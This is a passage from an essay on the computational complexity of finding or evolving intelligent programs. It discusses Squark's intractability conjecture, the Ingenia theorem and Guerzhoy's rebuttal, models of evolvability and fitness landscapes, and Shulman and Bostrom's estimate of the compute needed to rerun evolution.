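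Hassabis is right on this point. The fraction is infinitesimal because, as Shannon's count shows, nearly all possible problems are patternless tables. No learner does better than chance on the unseen entries of a typical table, so failing at them doesn't make a brain narrow. The theorems don't settle how much of people's success is due to adaptation to their ancestors' environment.

The range of problems in a test also affects what kind of program passes it. Real and colleagues generated data from small networks with random weights and used an evolutionary search to find programs that reproduced it. When all the data came from one network, the search produced a program with that network's weights written into it. With a hundred networks, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search found a program that learned the weights from examples. A program can therefore pass an intelligence test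 by memorising answers if the test is too narrow.

### The giant lookup table

The extreme case of memorised answers is a table with an entry for every possible input. Suppose the input is any string of 415 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, and the output is yes or no. A machine can find the right entry extremely fast by following a branching path for 3,320 turns, going left for each 0 bit and right for each 1. If the entries are the answers an ideal reasoner would give, the machine performs ideally within these limits without reasoning. Philosophers dispute whether such a machine would be intelligent, but a density based on performance has to count it as intelligent.

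A time limit on answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the ideal is out of reach. The obstacle here is the size of the table, which has about 10^1000 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If every bit has to be right, the table's density is 2^(−k), with k about 10^1000. Accepting a table with 90% of its answers correct lowers k by only about half.

But a short program that reasons slowly could work out every entry in the table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity might be a few thousand bits. Its Levin complexity, which also counts the logarithm of the running time, wouldn't be much higher. Computing 10^1000 entries adds about 3,320 bits, plus another 120 if each entry takes 10^36 steps, as in the earlier example of time-bounded induction. The table's rarity therefore depends enormously on the choice of measure, since k is about 10^1000 if we toss coins for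 the table itself and a few thousand if we toss them for a program that writes it.

The time-bounded induction program is short but far too slow to use, while the lookup table is fast but far too large to build. A practical mind has to be both small enough to build and fast enough to use. The share of programs that are intelligent depends on how short a program can be while meeting both limits, and neither example shows how short that is.

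### The genome as a ceiling

Biology provides one working example of intelligence. The human genome has about three billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify. The genome therefore contains about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This is the most information a person can inherit through DNA, including the information used to build the brain.

By the earlier formula, an upper bound on k gives a lower bound on density. If the inherited design has at most 6 billion essential bits, working designs make up at least 2^(−6,000,000,000) of the possibilities, or about one in 10^1,800,000,000. This bound is low enough to be compatible with almost any view about how rare intelligence is.

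The real number of essential bits is certainly smaller. About half the genome consists of repeated sequences, and many changes to the letters have no noticeable effect. Two unrelated people differ at several million positions, and both usually have working minds. Much of the genome that does matter builds livers, bones and other parts that a computer program wouldn't need. Even after subtracting all this, the figure would describe only one design, and there may be much shorter ones that evolution never reached.

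In another respect the genome is incomplete, because it works only inside a living cell, which reads it and carries out its instructions as a computer runs a program. A programmer running the same design on a silicon chip might have to add a simulation of the relevant chemistry. A child also learns an enormous amount from other people and from the world. These lessons aren't part of the inherited design, and they don't reduce its density if any ordinary childhood supplies them.

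The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, a limit he called the "genomic bottleneck". A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the connections.

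Rules can be much shorter than the wiring they produce. A list of the connections between a billion neurons in a square grid would have to name four neighbours for each neuron, at 30 bits per name, for a total of 120 billion bits. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes a few hundred bits at most. Zador suggested that the genomic bottleneck favours simple rules that work in many situations, because there is no room for separate instructions for each. He also thought that much animal behaviour comes from innate wiring rather than learning, so the inherited rules have to include far more than a general learning method. Nobody knows how few bits these rules would need.

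## Whether finding an intelligent program is itself intractable

If intelligent programs are rare, blind search for them is slow, but neither engineers nor evolution need to search blindly. The design problem, finding an intelligent program, is intractable only if every feasible method fails, including methods that learn from partial successes, examples or theory. There are two arguments for claims of this kind, but neither succeeds as it stands. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the LessWrong user Squark conjectures that designing an intelligent program from scratch is infeasible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no feasible method can learn a human-like program from samples of human behaviour.

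### Three analogies with NP-completeness

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are in NP. A fast method for any of them would be a universal tool, and Squark suspects mathematics generally rules out such tools, which the post calls "magic wands". An intelligent program would also be a magic wand, because we could give it all our other problems. Squark admits this comparison is vague.

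A second comparison involves Solomonoff induction with a time limit of T steps. A program can read at most T bits in T steps, so running every candidate takes about T × 2^T steps. Prediction means counting the T-bit strings that make the computer print the data so far, and finding what share of them make it print a 1 next. Squark notes that a fast way to count solutions would make this easy, and that a fast method for NP-complete problems would be enough for approximate probabilities.

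The third comparison is with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things we know when we haven't had time to work it out. For example, we may not know whether a certain 500-digit number has an even number of prime factors. Squark sees a compelling relation between logical uncertainty and the P versus NP question. One connection is that if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find any reasonably short proof, which would remove much of the uncertainty.

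All three comparisons concern what a finished mind would have to do, but the post's conclusion is about how hard it is to find one. The point that a fast method for NP-complete problems would make Solomonoff induction feasible only puts an upper limit on induction's difficulty, and the argument needs a lower limit. The evidence that induction is actually hard comes from cryptography. Squark also accepts that human brains presumably contain no fast method for NP-complete problems, so human-level intelligence can't require one.

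### The conjecture

Squark treats intelligence as a matter of degree and supposes that some measure gives every program a score. One example is a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that takes computing time into account, though Squark prefers a variant based on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance rather than one action at a time. The design problem is then to find the highest-scoring program of at most n bits. Exhaustive search would test about 2^(n+1) programs. Squark conjectures that every method takes exponential time in n, and guesses that a program's intelligence is related to its Levin complexity.

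If a computer can calculate scores quickly, the conjecture implies that P ≠ NP. Finding a program that reaches a given score would then be a problem in NP, because a proposed program could be checked quickly. If P equalled NP, a fast method would find the best program of each length. Proving the conjecture would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Assuming P ≠ NP isn't enough to prove the conjecture, though, because many problems in NP are easy. Squark would need to show that design problems can encode other hard problems, as Bayesian networks can encode satisfiability.

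The conjecture also concerns programs of ever greater length, while engineers want one program at a particular level of intelligence. A commenter on the post objected that complexity theory is a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level. For example, perfect play in chess provably takes exponential time in the worst case as the board grows, but programmers only needed to beat people on the ordinary 64-square board. Squark agreed that the design problem might take exponential time in general and still be feasible at the human level.

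Levin complexity partly avoids this difficulty because it applies to single programs. Suppose that the lowest Levin complexity of any human-level program is 60 and that testing a candidate is quick. A search through all programs in a sensible order then takes about 2^60 steps, or about a second on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. If the lowest value is 100, the search takes about 40,000 years, and if it is 1,000, the search is hopeless. Squark does not estimate the lowest value.

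### An easy module and a hard module

If designing an intelligent program is this hard, evolution should have failed too. Squark attributes evolution's success to luck combined with an observation selection effect. In an infinite universe, even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere, and only the places where intelligence evolved contain observers who can ask how it happened.

To fit this to the history of life on Earth, Squark divides human intelligence into two modules. Natural selection can improve the easy module, E, in the ordinary way. The hard module, H, contains most of the Levin complexity. The history then has three stages.

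1. An early version of E evolves together with h, a rough heuristic that does H's job in many cases within a fairly narrow domain.
2. H appears by sheer luck, perhaps in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and takes the place of h.
3. Selection rapidly adapts E to work with H, which produces modern humans.

With two modules, one lucky step can precede a burst of ordinary evolution, which lets Squark reconcile a recent lucky step with the roughly even spacing that theorists expect of hard steps. Squark says that an E-like trait that evolved shortly before H would count against the model. H would then have appeared almost as soon as it had something to work with, which would be surprising if H were as improbable as the model supposes. The best candidate Squark could think of was hands, which the post dates to about 100 million years ago, too early to rule the model out.

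The model is weakest on the relation between h and H. If H consists of 200 particular bits and none of them helps until all are in place, a random attempt succeeds about once in 10^60 tries. But h already performs H's function, though badly, and selection can usually improve it if some small change makes it work slightly better. Squark's argument therefore requires that no chain of useful changes lead from h to H, and the post gives no evidence for this.

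Squark uses the model to predict that, if nobody can feasibly find another H, anyone who wants superhuman intelligence will have to reverse-engineer the human brain. They could then improve E inside a brain, or extract H, emulate it in software and write a new E from scratch. Squark expects a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider, and thinks an authoritarian state would probably attempt it first because the public in liberal countries would oppose it. Since H would stay the same, how intelligent the result could be would depend on how much E can be improved.

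Squark later called the post's treatment of observation selection unforgivably oversimplified. After reading Shulman and Bostrom's paper, Squark still thought superintelligence based on the human brain was the main scenario to plan for.

### Objections to the conjecture

Several readers pointed out that people aren't magic wands, so a machine that matched them wouldn't be one either. Squark replied that the difficulty of producing an agent grows very fast with its intelligence, and that the argument doesn't require a sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent programs. This answers the objection but leaves open whether the human level comes early or late on that curve.

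Another reader argued that even a proof that the design problem is NP-hard would be no evidence about whether human level can be reached, since some NP-hard optimisation problems have good approximate solutions that are easy to find. Squark otherwise agreed, but would count such a proof as evidence that design is infeasible. A third reader added that for many problems, no fast method can get within a certain distance of the best answer unless P = NP.

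Satisfiability shows how sharp this limit can be. If each bracket of a formula contains three different letters, setting every letter by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths (87.5%) of the brackets on average. Guaranteeing any larger fixed share, such as 88%, is NP-hard and so intractable in the worst case, even for formulas that have a perfect solution. If the design problem has a threshold like this, we can't work out from NP-hardness alone which side of it people are on.

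Levin complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so for any program we could hope to use, it mostly measures how much information the program contains. One commenter gave the example of a huge satisfiability problem that might take 2^100 years to solve. The running time adds only about 160 bits, while writing the problem down takes several kilobytes. The commenter thought this made Levin complexity the wrong measure and suggested adding the running time itself to the length. That would fit blind search worse, since each extra bit of length doubles the work of the search.

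High information content doesn't by itself make something hard to produce. The same commenter had earlier noted that random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity but are trivial to produce. Squark answered that the post was about Levin complexity. But Levin complexity is never lower than Kolmogorov complexity, so the point still holds. A typical string of 1,000 coin tosses has a Levin complexity of about 1,000 or more, and anyone with a coin can make one in about an hour. For the conjecture to show that an intelligent program is hard to find, every acceptable program must have a high Levin complexity, and acceptable programs must also be a tiny share of all programs.

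Information can also come from outside the program. No short program could print the Manhattan phone book, but the telephone company compiled it from its own records. A search that builds on partial successes also doesn't need to try every program. For instance, the evolutionary search that Real and colleagues ran found a learning program that blind search would almost certainly have missed.

The commenter who disliked the logarithm also proposed a way around the search. A program for finding intelligent programs can return the search code instead of running it. When the returned code starts up, it carries out the search and runs whatever it finds, so it is itself a short intelligent program with a long start-up. Squark replied that a measure of intelligence that counts computing time would penalise the long start-up, so the program wouldn't rank as intelligent. This reply works if the start-up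 takes longer than the age of the universe. If it takes twenty years, the program is much like a person, and whether to count those years is a choice in defining the measure. Learning is a start-up of this kind, so a short program that reached human level by learning in feasible time would refute the conjecture for that level.

The decisive disagreement was about creativity. A commenter argued that human problem solving comes from many heuristic modules, not from a single H that appeared from nowhere. The commenter's example was mathematicians, who reuse spatial abilities that evolved for leaping between branches. Squark replied that the modules are "so heuristic" that nobody could practically invent them without copying the brain.

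That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about one kind of design, and complexity theory doesn't support it. Squark's argument requires that even the simplest human-level program has a Levin complexity of at least a hundred or so, that partial successes do little to guide the search, and that the missing information is available only from a brain.

### AI-by-Learning

Even if someone has to copy the answer from people, they might not need to study brain tissue, because a program could learn from the enormous record of what people do and say. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that this method is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. She wants a program that behaves roughly as people do.

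Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. In the formal version, each situation is a string of n bits and each behaviour a string of m bits. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. Dr Ingenia receives a size limit K and a way to sample from D. She must find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random samples, satisfies

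Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations s drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and the definition treats the number of human-like behaviours as the same in every situation. The functions δ and ε only have to be non-negligible, which means that for some fixed power d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough.

This standard is extremely low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which 64 are human-like in each situation, so guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. If n = 100 and both δ and ε are 1/n², Dr Ingenia needs to find a program that succeeds 6.26% of the time, and to do so in only one of every 10,000 attempts.

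Her other conditions are ideal as well. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and she may use any learning method, present or future. A suitable program definitely exists, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is a form of computation. They also allow every candidate algorithm to run in polynomial time, so the result doesn't depend on minds being slow and is compatible with the tractable cognition thesis. Real engineers work under worse conditions, so if her task is intractable, theirs should be too.

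### The Ingenia theorem

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem Hirahara had already shown to be intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we can sample pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x has n bits and y is one bit. We also get a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds.

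- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y correctly with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which of two cases holds, and the cases are as far apart as they could be. With n = 400 and γ = 1/2, the best short program is right either always or at most about 50.0001% of the time. The cases are still hard to tell apart because we would have to find the perfect program.

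Now suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly. We can use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the one human-like behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time. Set K = k.
2. Run M many times, with fresh samples each time, and collect the programs it produces.
3. Test each program on more fresh samples and keep the most accurate.
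4. If that program does clearly better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

Suppose, for instance, that M finds a program with 60% accuracy once in a hundred runs whenever a perfect one exists. After 500 runs, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. We test each program on 10,000 new samples and set the pass mark at 55%. A program that is 60% accurate almost always passes. In the chance case, every program of at most k bits is right about half the time, and a score of 55% would be ten standard deviations above the average. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer.

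Because δ and ε are non-negligible, the numbers of runs and tests needed grow only polynomially with n. The whole procedure would therefore be fast, which contradicts the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such M exists. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproved assumption, here that some NP problems have no fast solution even with randomness.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to scale up to situations of human complexity will use astronomical amounts of time and data, and that an AI built in the next few decades is overwhelmingly unlikely to resemble a human mind. Whatever engineers do build, they say, must be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning, since these also have to handle an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building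 a mind in pieces wouldn't help either, because if engineers could feasibly build and assemble the pieces, they could feasibly build the whole.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In a reply a few weeks later, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argued that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast process could generate. Step 1 of the reduction takes whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies and passes it to M as though it described people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on such a distribution, in which case the reduction gives no contradiction.

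Human behaviour has a lot of structure. If the situations are photographs, they share the statistical regularities of natural images, and if the behaviours are chess moves, they follow the rules of chess. A learner can use this structure to rule out most distributions in advance. The appendix to the original paper requires M to work regardless of the distribution, and Guerzhoy accepts that the proof is valid on that reading. But the proof then shows only that no fast method can learn every function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

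Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012.

The low standard for success in the formal definition also confirms that the hardness comes from allowing any distribution. This standard makes the theorem stronger for arbitrary distributions, but a trivial program can meet it for real human behaviour. Suppose again that 64 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like in each situation, and that standing still is one of them in a fifth of situations. A program that always stands still then succeeds 20% of the time, far above the 6.25% for guessing, so it solves AI-by-Learning.

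If a suitable program exists for a single distribution, there is also a fast learner that ignores its data and prints a stored copy of that program. Nobody knows how to write this learner for human behaviour, but the theorem concerns whether a fast learner exists. A hardness proof therefore needs a family of distributions, just as a cipher needs many possible keys, and the learner must not know in advance which distribution it will face.

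Children are a less artificial example. They start with an inherited design of at most 750 megabytes and learn to behave like the people around them within a couple of decades. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a feasible procedure for learning human behaviour already exists. Engineers may still be unable to reproduce it if they don't know what a newborn brain contributes. This returns to Squark's question of whether they could find something equivalent, which the Ingenia theorem doesn't address.

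In the chance case, the promise covers only programs of up to k bits, so the reduction, as van Rooij and colleagues state it, also applies only to learners whose programs are no longer than that. An engineer might accept a program ten times longer than the shortest perfect one. Cryptography extends the intractability to longer programs for arbitrary distributions, since no feasible learner can find a program of any length that predicts the labels of a pseudorandom function, but this does not show that human behaviour resembles such a function.

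### Repairing the proof

A correct proof of this kind would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that without one, nobody can rigorously reduce a mathematical problem to a problem about D, although it might be possible to check such a reduction empirically. A proof can't simply assume that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, because it isn't.

Another possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble information, so perhaps some of the pairs (s, b) are as hard to predict as the output of a cipher. Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with this. Working memory is small, so people usually need pen and paper to carry out a long algorithm. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down along the way, and the task may no longer be natural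 if the data leave it out. An extreme case is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and never used again. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the pad, but no other person could either, so failing at this would hardly make a machine less human-like.

People may also follow only algorithms they already know, or close variants of them. If the training data contained code for each of these algorithms, a learner could probably learn to follow them too. To succeed, the repair would have to identify a set of situations that matters for human-level intelligence and is provably hard to learn from complete data.

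A proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learner. Despite the no-free-lunch theorems, every computable function has a learner that suits it. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, a neural network that detects the same local patterns in every part of an image. Researchers think it is easy to train on photographs because photographs consist largely of such patterns. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find a bias that suits human behaviour equally well, though they may never find one.

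Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. That is a fair objection to someone who claims certainty, but the lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to expect failure. Researchers solved the 85,900-city travelling salesman problem exactly, using a method that wasn't guaranteed to be fast.

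*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up article from the same year, repeats the original conclusion and predicts that the Sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning, but it doesn't answer the objection about the distribution. Until someone answers it, the theorem supports only the much narrower conclusion that engineers can't rely on a method that would learn every fast process from examples.

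### Intractability and evolved minds

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve, such as uncomputability, intractability or a lack of capacity to represent the right program. He finds that a surprising number are ultimately about learnability. On this view, a suitable program may exist and run quickly, but no learner could find it with a feasible amount of data. He puts the Ingenia theorem in this group and praises it for being precise enough that critics can find its error.

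He also raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks that producing human-level minds is intractable. Earth is a physical system, and it produced human beings. If P ≠ NP would make this intractable for a physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, perhaps with an observation selection effect to explain why we see it. Guerzhoy thinks it is clearly better to doubt that P ≠ NP, since some computer scientists do doubt it, but Squark chose the improbable event.

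But P = NP would not be enough to explain the existence of people. A fast method for NP problems would exist, but evolution would still have had to use it or something equivalent, and mutation and selection don't look like a general solver for NP-complete problems. A simpler explanation would be that the problem evolution solved was tractable. A problem that is hard in the worst case can have easy instances, and neither the Ingenia theorem nor Squark's conjecture shows that this instance was hard. Evolution only needed to find variants that survived slightly better than their neighbours. It didn't have to find the best program of a given length or learn from samples of human behaviour. Its odds of reaching human intelligence depend on how far a search for slightly better variants can go in the time available.

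## How far evolution's search could reach

The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth, as Shulman and Bostrom report. He argued that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force, and a simple calculation supports this. If every creature were an independent random draw, 10^40 draws would probably include a working design only if more than about one in 10^40, or 2^(−133), of the possible genomes worked. Such a design has at most about 133 essential bits, which fit into 67 letters of DNA. Baum also guessed that the human genome might contain about 10 megabytes (80 million bits) of effective information, according to Palermo (2020).

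### The trial budget

Baum's lower figure is too low if it includes microbes, since about 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, according to a count cited by Shulman and Bostrom. Other evidence fits his upper figure better. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles* estimates that if microbial mats covered between 0.1% and 100% of the early continents, their cells divided between 7 × 10^22 and 10^28 times a day. At those rates, they would have divided between 10^35 and 10^40 times in three billion years.

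The exact number of trials matters little, because multiplying it by a thousand adds only ten bits. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, calculate that living things transcribe their DNA at more than 10^24 letters a second. If every letter transcribed at that rate over four billion years counted as a separate trial, the total would be about 10^41, which would raise the limit from 133 bits to 136. Baum considered only one planet, but a trillion planets like Earth would add only 40 bits.

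Evolution had far fewer trials for brains. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects alive today at 10^19. At that population, ten generations a year for a billion years would produce 10^29 insects, enough to find about 96 particular bits by chance. A million apes per generation for a million generations makes 10^12 apes, enough for about 40 bits. If Squark's hard module H needed 200 particular bits at once, the chance that any of those apes had it would be about one in 10^48.

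Selection does far better when partial successes help. Suppose a design has 1,000 essential bits, half of them wrong at the start, and each correction slightly improves survival. A hill climber that changes one random bit at a time and keeps improvements needs about 6,800 attempts on average, while blind sampling needs about 10^301. The physicist David MacKay calculated a speed limit for selection in a simple model where each bit of the genome contributes separately to fitness. A population without sex gains about one bit per generation, while one with sex can gain up to roughly the square root of the genome's length in bits. Even at one bit per generation, worms with a one-week generation would accumulate 80 million bits in about 1.5 million years.

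So evolution had plenty of time if a slope like this leads to intelligence. Real slopes may be much less convenient, and several mathematical models describe what selection can do on them.

### Evolvability

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. An organism faces conditions x, each a list of n yes-or-no facts, such as which chemicals are present. An ideal function f gives the best response to each condition, and the organism's own function r gives its actual response. With responses written as +1 and −1, the organism's performance is

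Perf(r) = E[f(x) × r(x)]

where E is the average over the conditions that the organism meets. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement half of the time scores 0. Each generation proceeds as follows.

1. The organism produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant meets a limited number of conditions, which gives a rough estimate of its performance.
3. A mutant that does better by a set margin takes over. If there is none, one that does about equally well takes over.

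A class of functions is evolvable if a single mutation scheme can reach a performance above 1 − ε for every ideal function in the class. The numbers of mutants, conditions and generations may grow only polynomially with n and 1/ε.

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions, rules such as "make the enzyme if A, B and C are all present", are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally likely. If that example is the ideal rule, a rule that checks only A gives the right response 62.5% of the time, and one that checks A and B does so 87.5% of the time. A mutation that adds B to the first rule therefore helps noticeably.

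Parity functions are not evolvable under the same conditions. A parity function depends on whether the number of chemicals present from a particular set is odd or even. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all combinations of chemicals present. With 50 chemicals, all but one of the roughly 10^15 parity functions therefore score zero, however many of the correct chemicals they include. Evolving through other kinds of rules doesn't help either, because any one rule can resemble only a few of the parity functions.

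A learner that sees individual examples can easily find the correct parity function by solving a set of linear equations. Evolution has less information, because it receives only an overall score. An animal that learns from individual cases could therefore acquire rules in its lifetime that selection could not feasibly build into its genes. Evolution needed to find a way of learning, which may be much easier than finding everything that people can learn.

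The model assumes a fixed ideal function, and its results depend on how partial success affects fitness. For example, rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off can evolve under any distribution of conditions if a clear margin separates the sums from the cut-off and large errors reduce fitness more than small ones. Nobody has shown whether the functions a brain needs belong to an evolvable class.

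### Long uphill paths

A path of fitness improvements can also be too long for evolution to complete. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype (a complete set of genes), and two genotypes are neighbours if they differ in one gene. A local peak is a genotype that is fitter than all of its neighbours. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, shows that a population on a fixed landscape may not reach a local peak soon, although biologists commonly assume that it does.

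In the NK model, each of N genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on its own variant and those of K other genes. When K = 0, every gene can improve separately, like the dials of a lock that clicks as each one is set correctly. When K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which the length of every uphill path to a peak grows exponentially with N. At one step a year, a path of 2^40 steps would take about a trillion years.

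Finding a local peak on these landscapes is also complete for PLS, the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. If any problem in PLS can't be solved in polynomial time, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on every landscape with K = 2. This includes processes that biologists haven't discovered and ones that sometimes move to lower fitness.

In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev extended this work to landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill route to it. A population that always adopts the fittest available mutation can miss the short route and take exponentially many steps. *Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four* (2024) gives examples in which the genes interact in a simple network. Pathwidth is like treewidth, except that the groups of variables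 must form a line. A pathwidth of four means at most five genes per group. An engineer who knew the network could find the highest peak quickly by working through the groups in order, as in the algorithm for Bayesian networks. Selection can't do this because it responds only to the fitness of variants that exist.

These results are weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. Organisms on an uphill path of exponential length can keep improving practically indefinitely, and intelligence might appear anywhere along it. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints to understand the complexity of local search*, describe such landscapes as a source of open-ended evolution. Because their own work concerns the worst case, they also suggest that future work on randomised search may identify more landscapes with easily reached peaks. The models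 also assume a fixed landscape, but predators, parasites and competitors constantly change the real one.

### Starting near the target

Selection can guide a population towards a target sequence only once the population reaches the region where steps towards the target improve fitness. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) show that on many fitness landscapes, the time a population takes to find a genetic sequence of L letters that performs a new function grows exponentially with L, even if selection favours improvements over a broad region around the target.

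Suppose selection on a gene of 1,000 letters begins to help only when half of them are correct. A random sequence has about a quarter of its letters correct, and only about one in 10^64 has at least half. A population drifting at random would therefore use up 10^40 trials long before it found a sequence that selection could improve. Many targets don't solve the problem if they are spread evenly through the space of sequences and remain an exponentially small share of it.

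Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a process, which they call regeneration, that makes the search time polynomial. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy can change while the original keeps working. Most changed copies are useless, but further accidents produce new copies that start from the same sequence. If that sequence is only a few letters away from one with the new function, evolution can repeat a short search instead of exploring the whole space.

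A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes. If three particular changes would give it a new function, three random changes in a row will produce them about once in 4.5 billion tries. If it needs ten particular changes, ten random changes will produce them about once in 10^28 tries. For any fixed number of needed changes, the search time is polynomial in the length of the gene, but it rises steeply as that number grows. Evolution can therefore find a new function quickly in this way only if some existing gene is within a few changes of it.

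The model concerns a single sequence, but a brain depends on thousands of genes that selection can improve at different times. It also doesn't specify how often useful functions lie close together. If they usually do, evolution can build on old parts indefinitely, and the distance from a random sequence doesn't matter.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

*To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) compares blind search, selection and deliberate design in a single model. The organism is a computer program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation can be any program that turns one organism into another, and a mutation of n bits has probability 2^(−n). The mutant replaces the organism if it outputs a larger number. Chaitin estimates how many mutations the organism needs to reach the largest number that a program of up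 to N bits can output.

| Type of search | Mutations needed | With N = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive, starting from scratch each time | About 2^N | 10^301 |
| Cumulative, with random mutations | About N² | 1,000,000 |
| Designed, with mutations that Chaitin chose | About N | 1,000 |

His proof uses the number Ω, the probability that a program made of random coin tosses eventually stops. Anyone who knew the first N bits of Ω could calculate a number close to the largest one. Each organism contains an estimate of Ω that is too low, and mutation k adds 1/2^k to it. If the new estimate is too high, the mutant fails because it runs forever without outputting a number. Otherwise the new estimate is an improvement. Trying the mutations in order, starting from k = 1, settles one bit of Ω at a time. In the random version, the mutations come in any order, but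 mutation k takes only about log k bits to describe, so it turns up about once in k tries. The waiting times for mutations 1 to N therefore add up to about N² tries.

Because of the halting problem, Chaitin has to give the model an oracle that identifies the mutants that never stop. This feedback guides the search, as the lock's clicks do. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* also points out that the organisms have unlimited resources. The model has no competing populations, and its mutations can rewrite a whole organism intelligently. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* attributes the speed-up to how Chaitin draws mutations, since uniformly random mutations would take exponential time.

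Chaitin admits that the work is at best a sketch of a theory and that using the oracle for mutations is questionable. He does prove that random variation in his model can be nearly as fast as design if each small success is detectable. But the model provides no evidence that such successes exist in nature on the way to intelligence.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Another way to measure evolution's search is by how much computing it would take to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate this from the number of neurons, because testing a brain design means running the brain. They give each of the 10^19 insects 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 10^24 neurons. This is deliberately high, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They multiply by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Before agriculture, fewer than 10^7 people were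 alive at a time, so human brains contained less than a ten-millionth of all neurons.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and models that treat groups of neurons together can reduce this by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million operations per second, and a still more detailed one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Shulman and Bostrom then suppose that the computer must simulate a billion years in one year.

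| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Operations per second for each neuron | 1 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| Speed-up to fit a billion years into one | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Operations per second for the whole simulation | 10^34 | 1.2 × 10^44 |
| Range that Shulman and Bostrom print | 10^31 | 10^44 |

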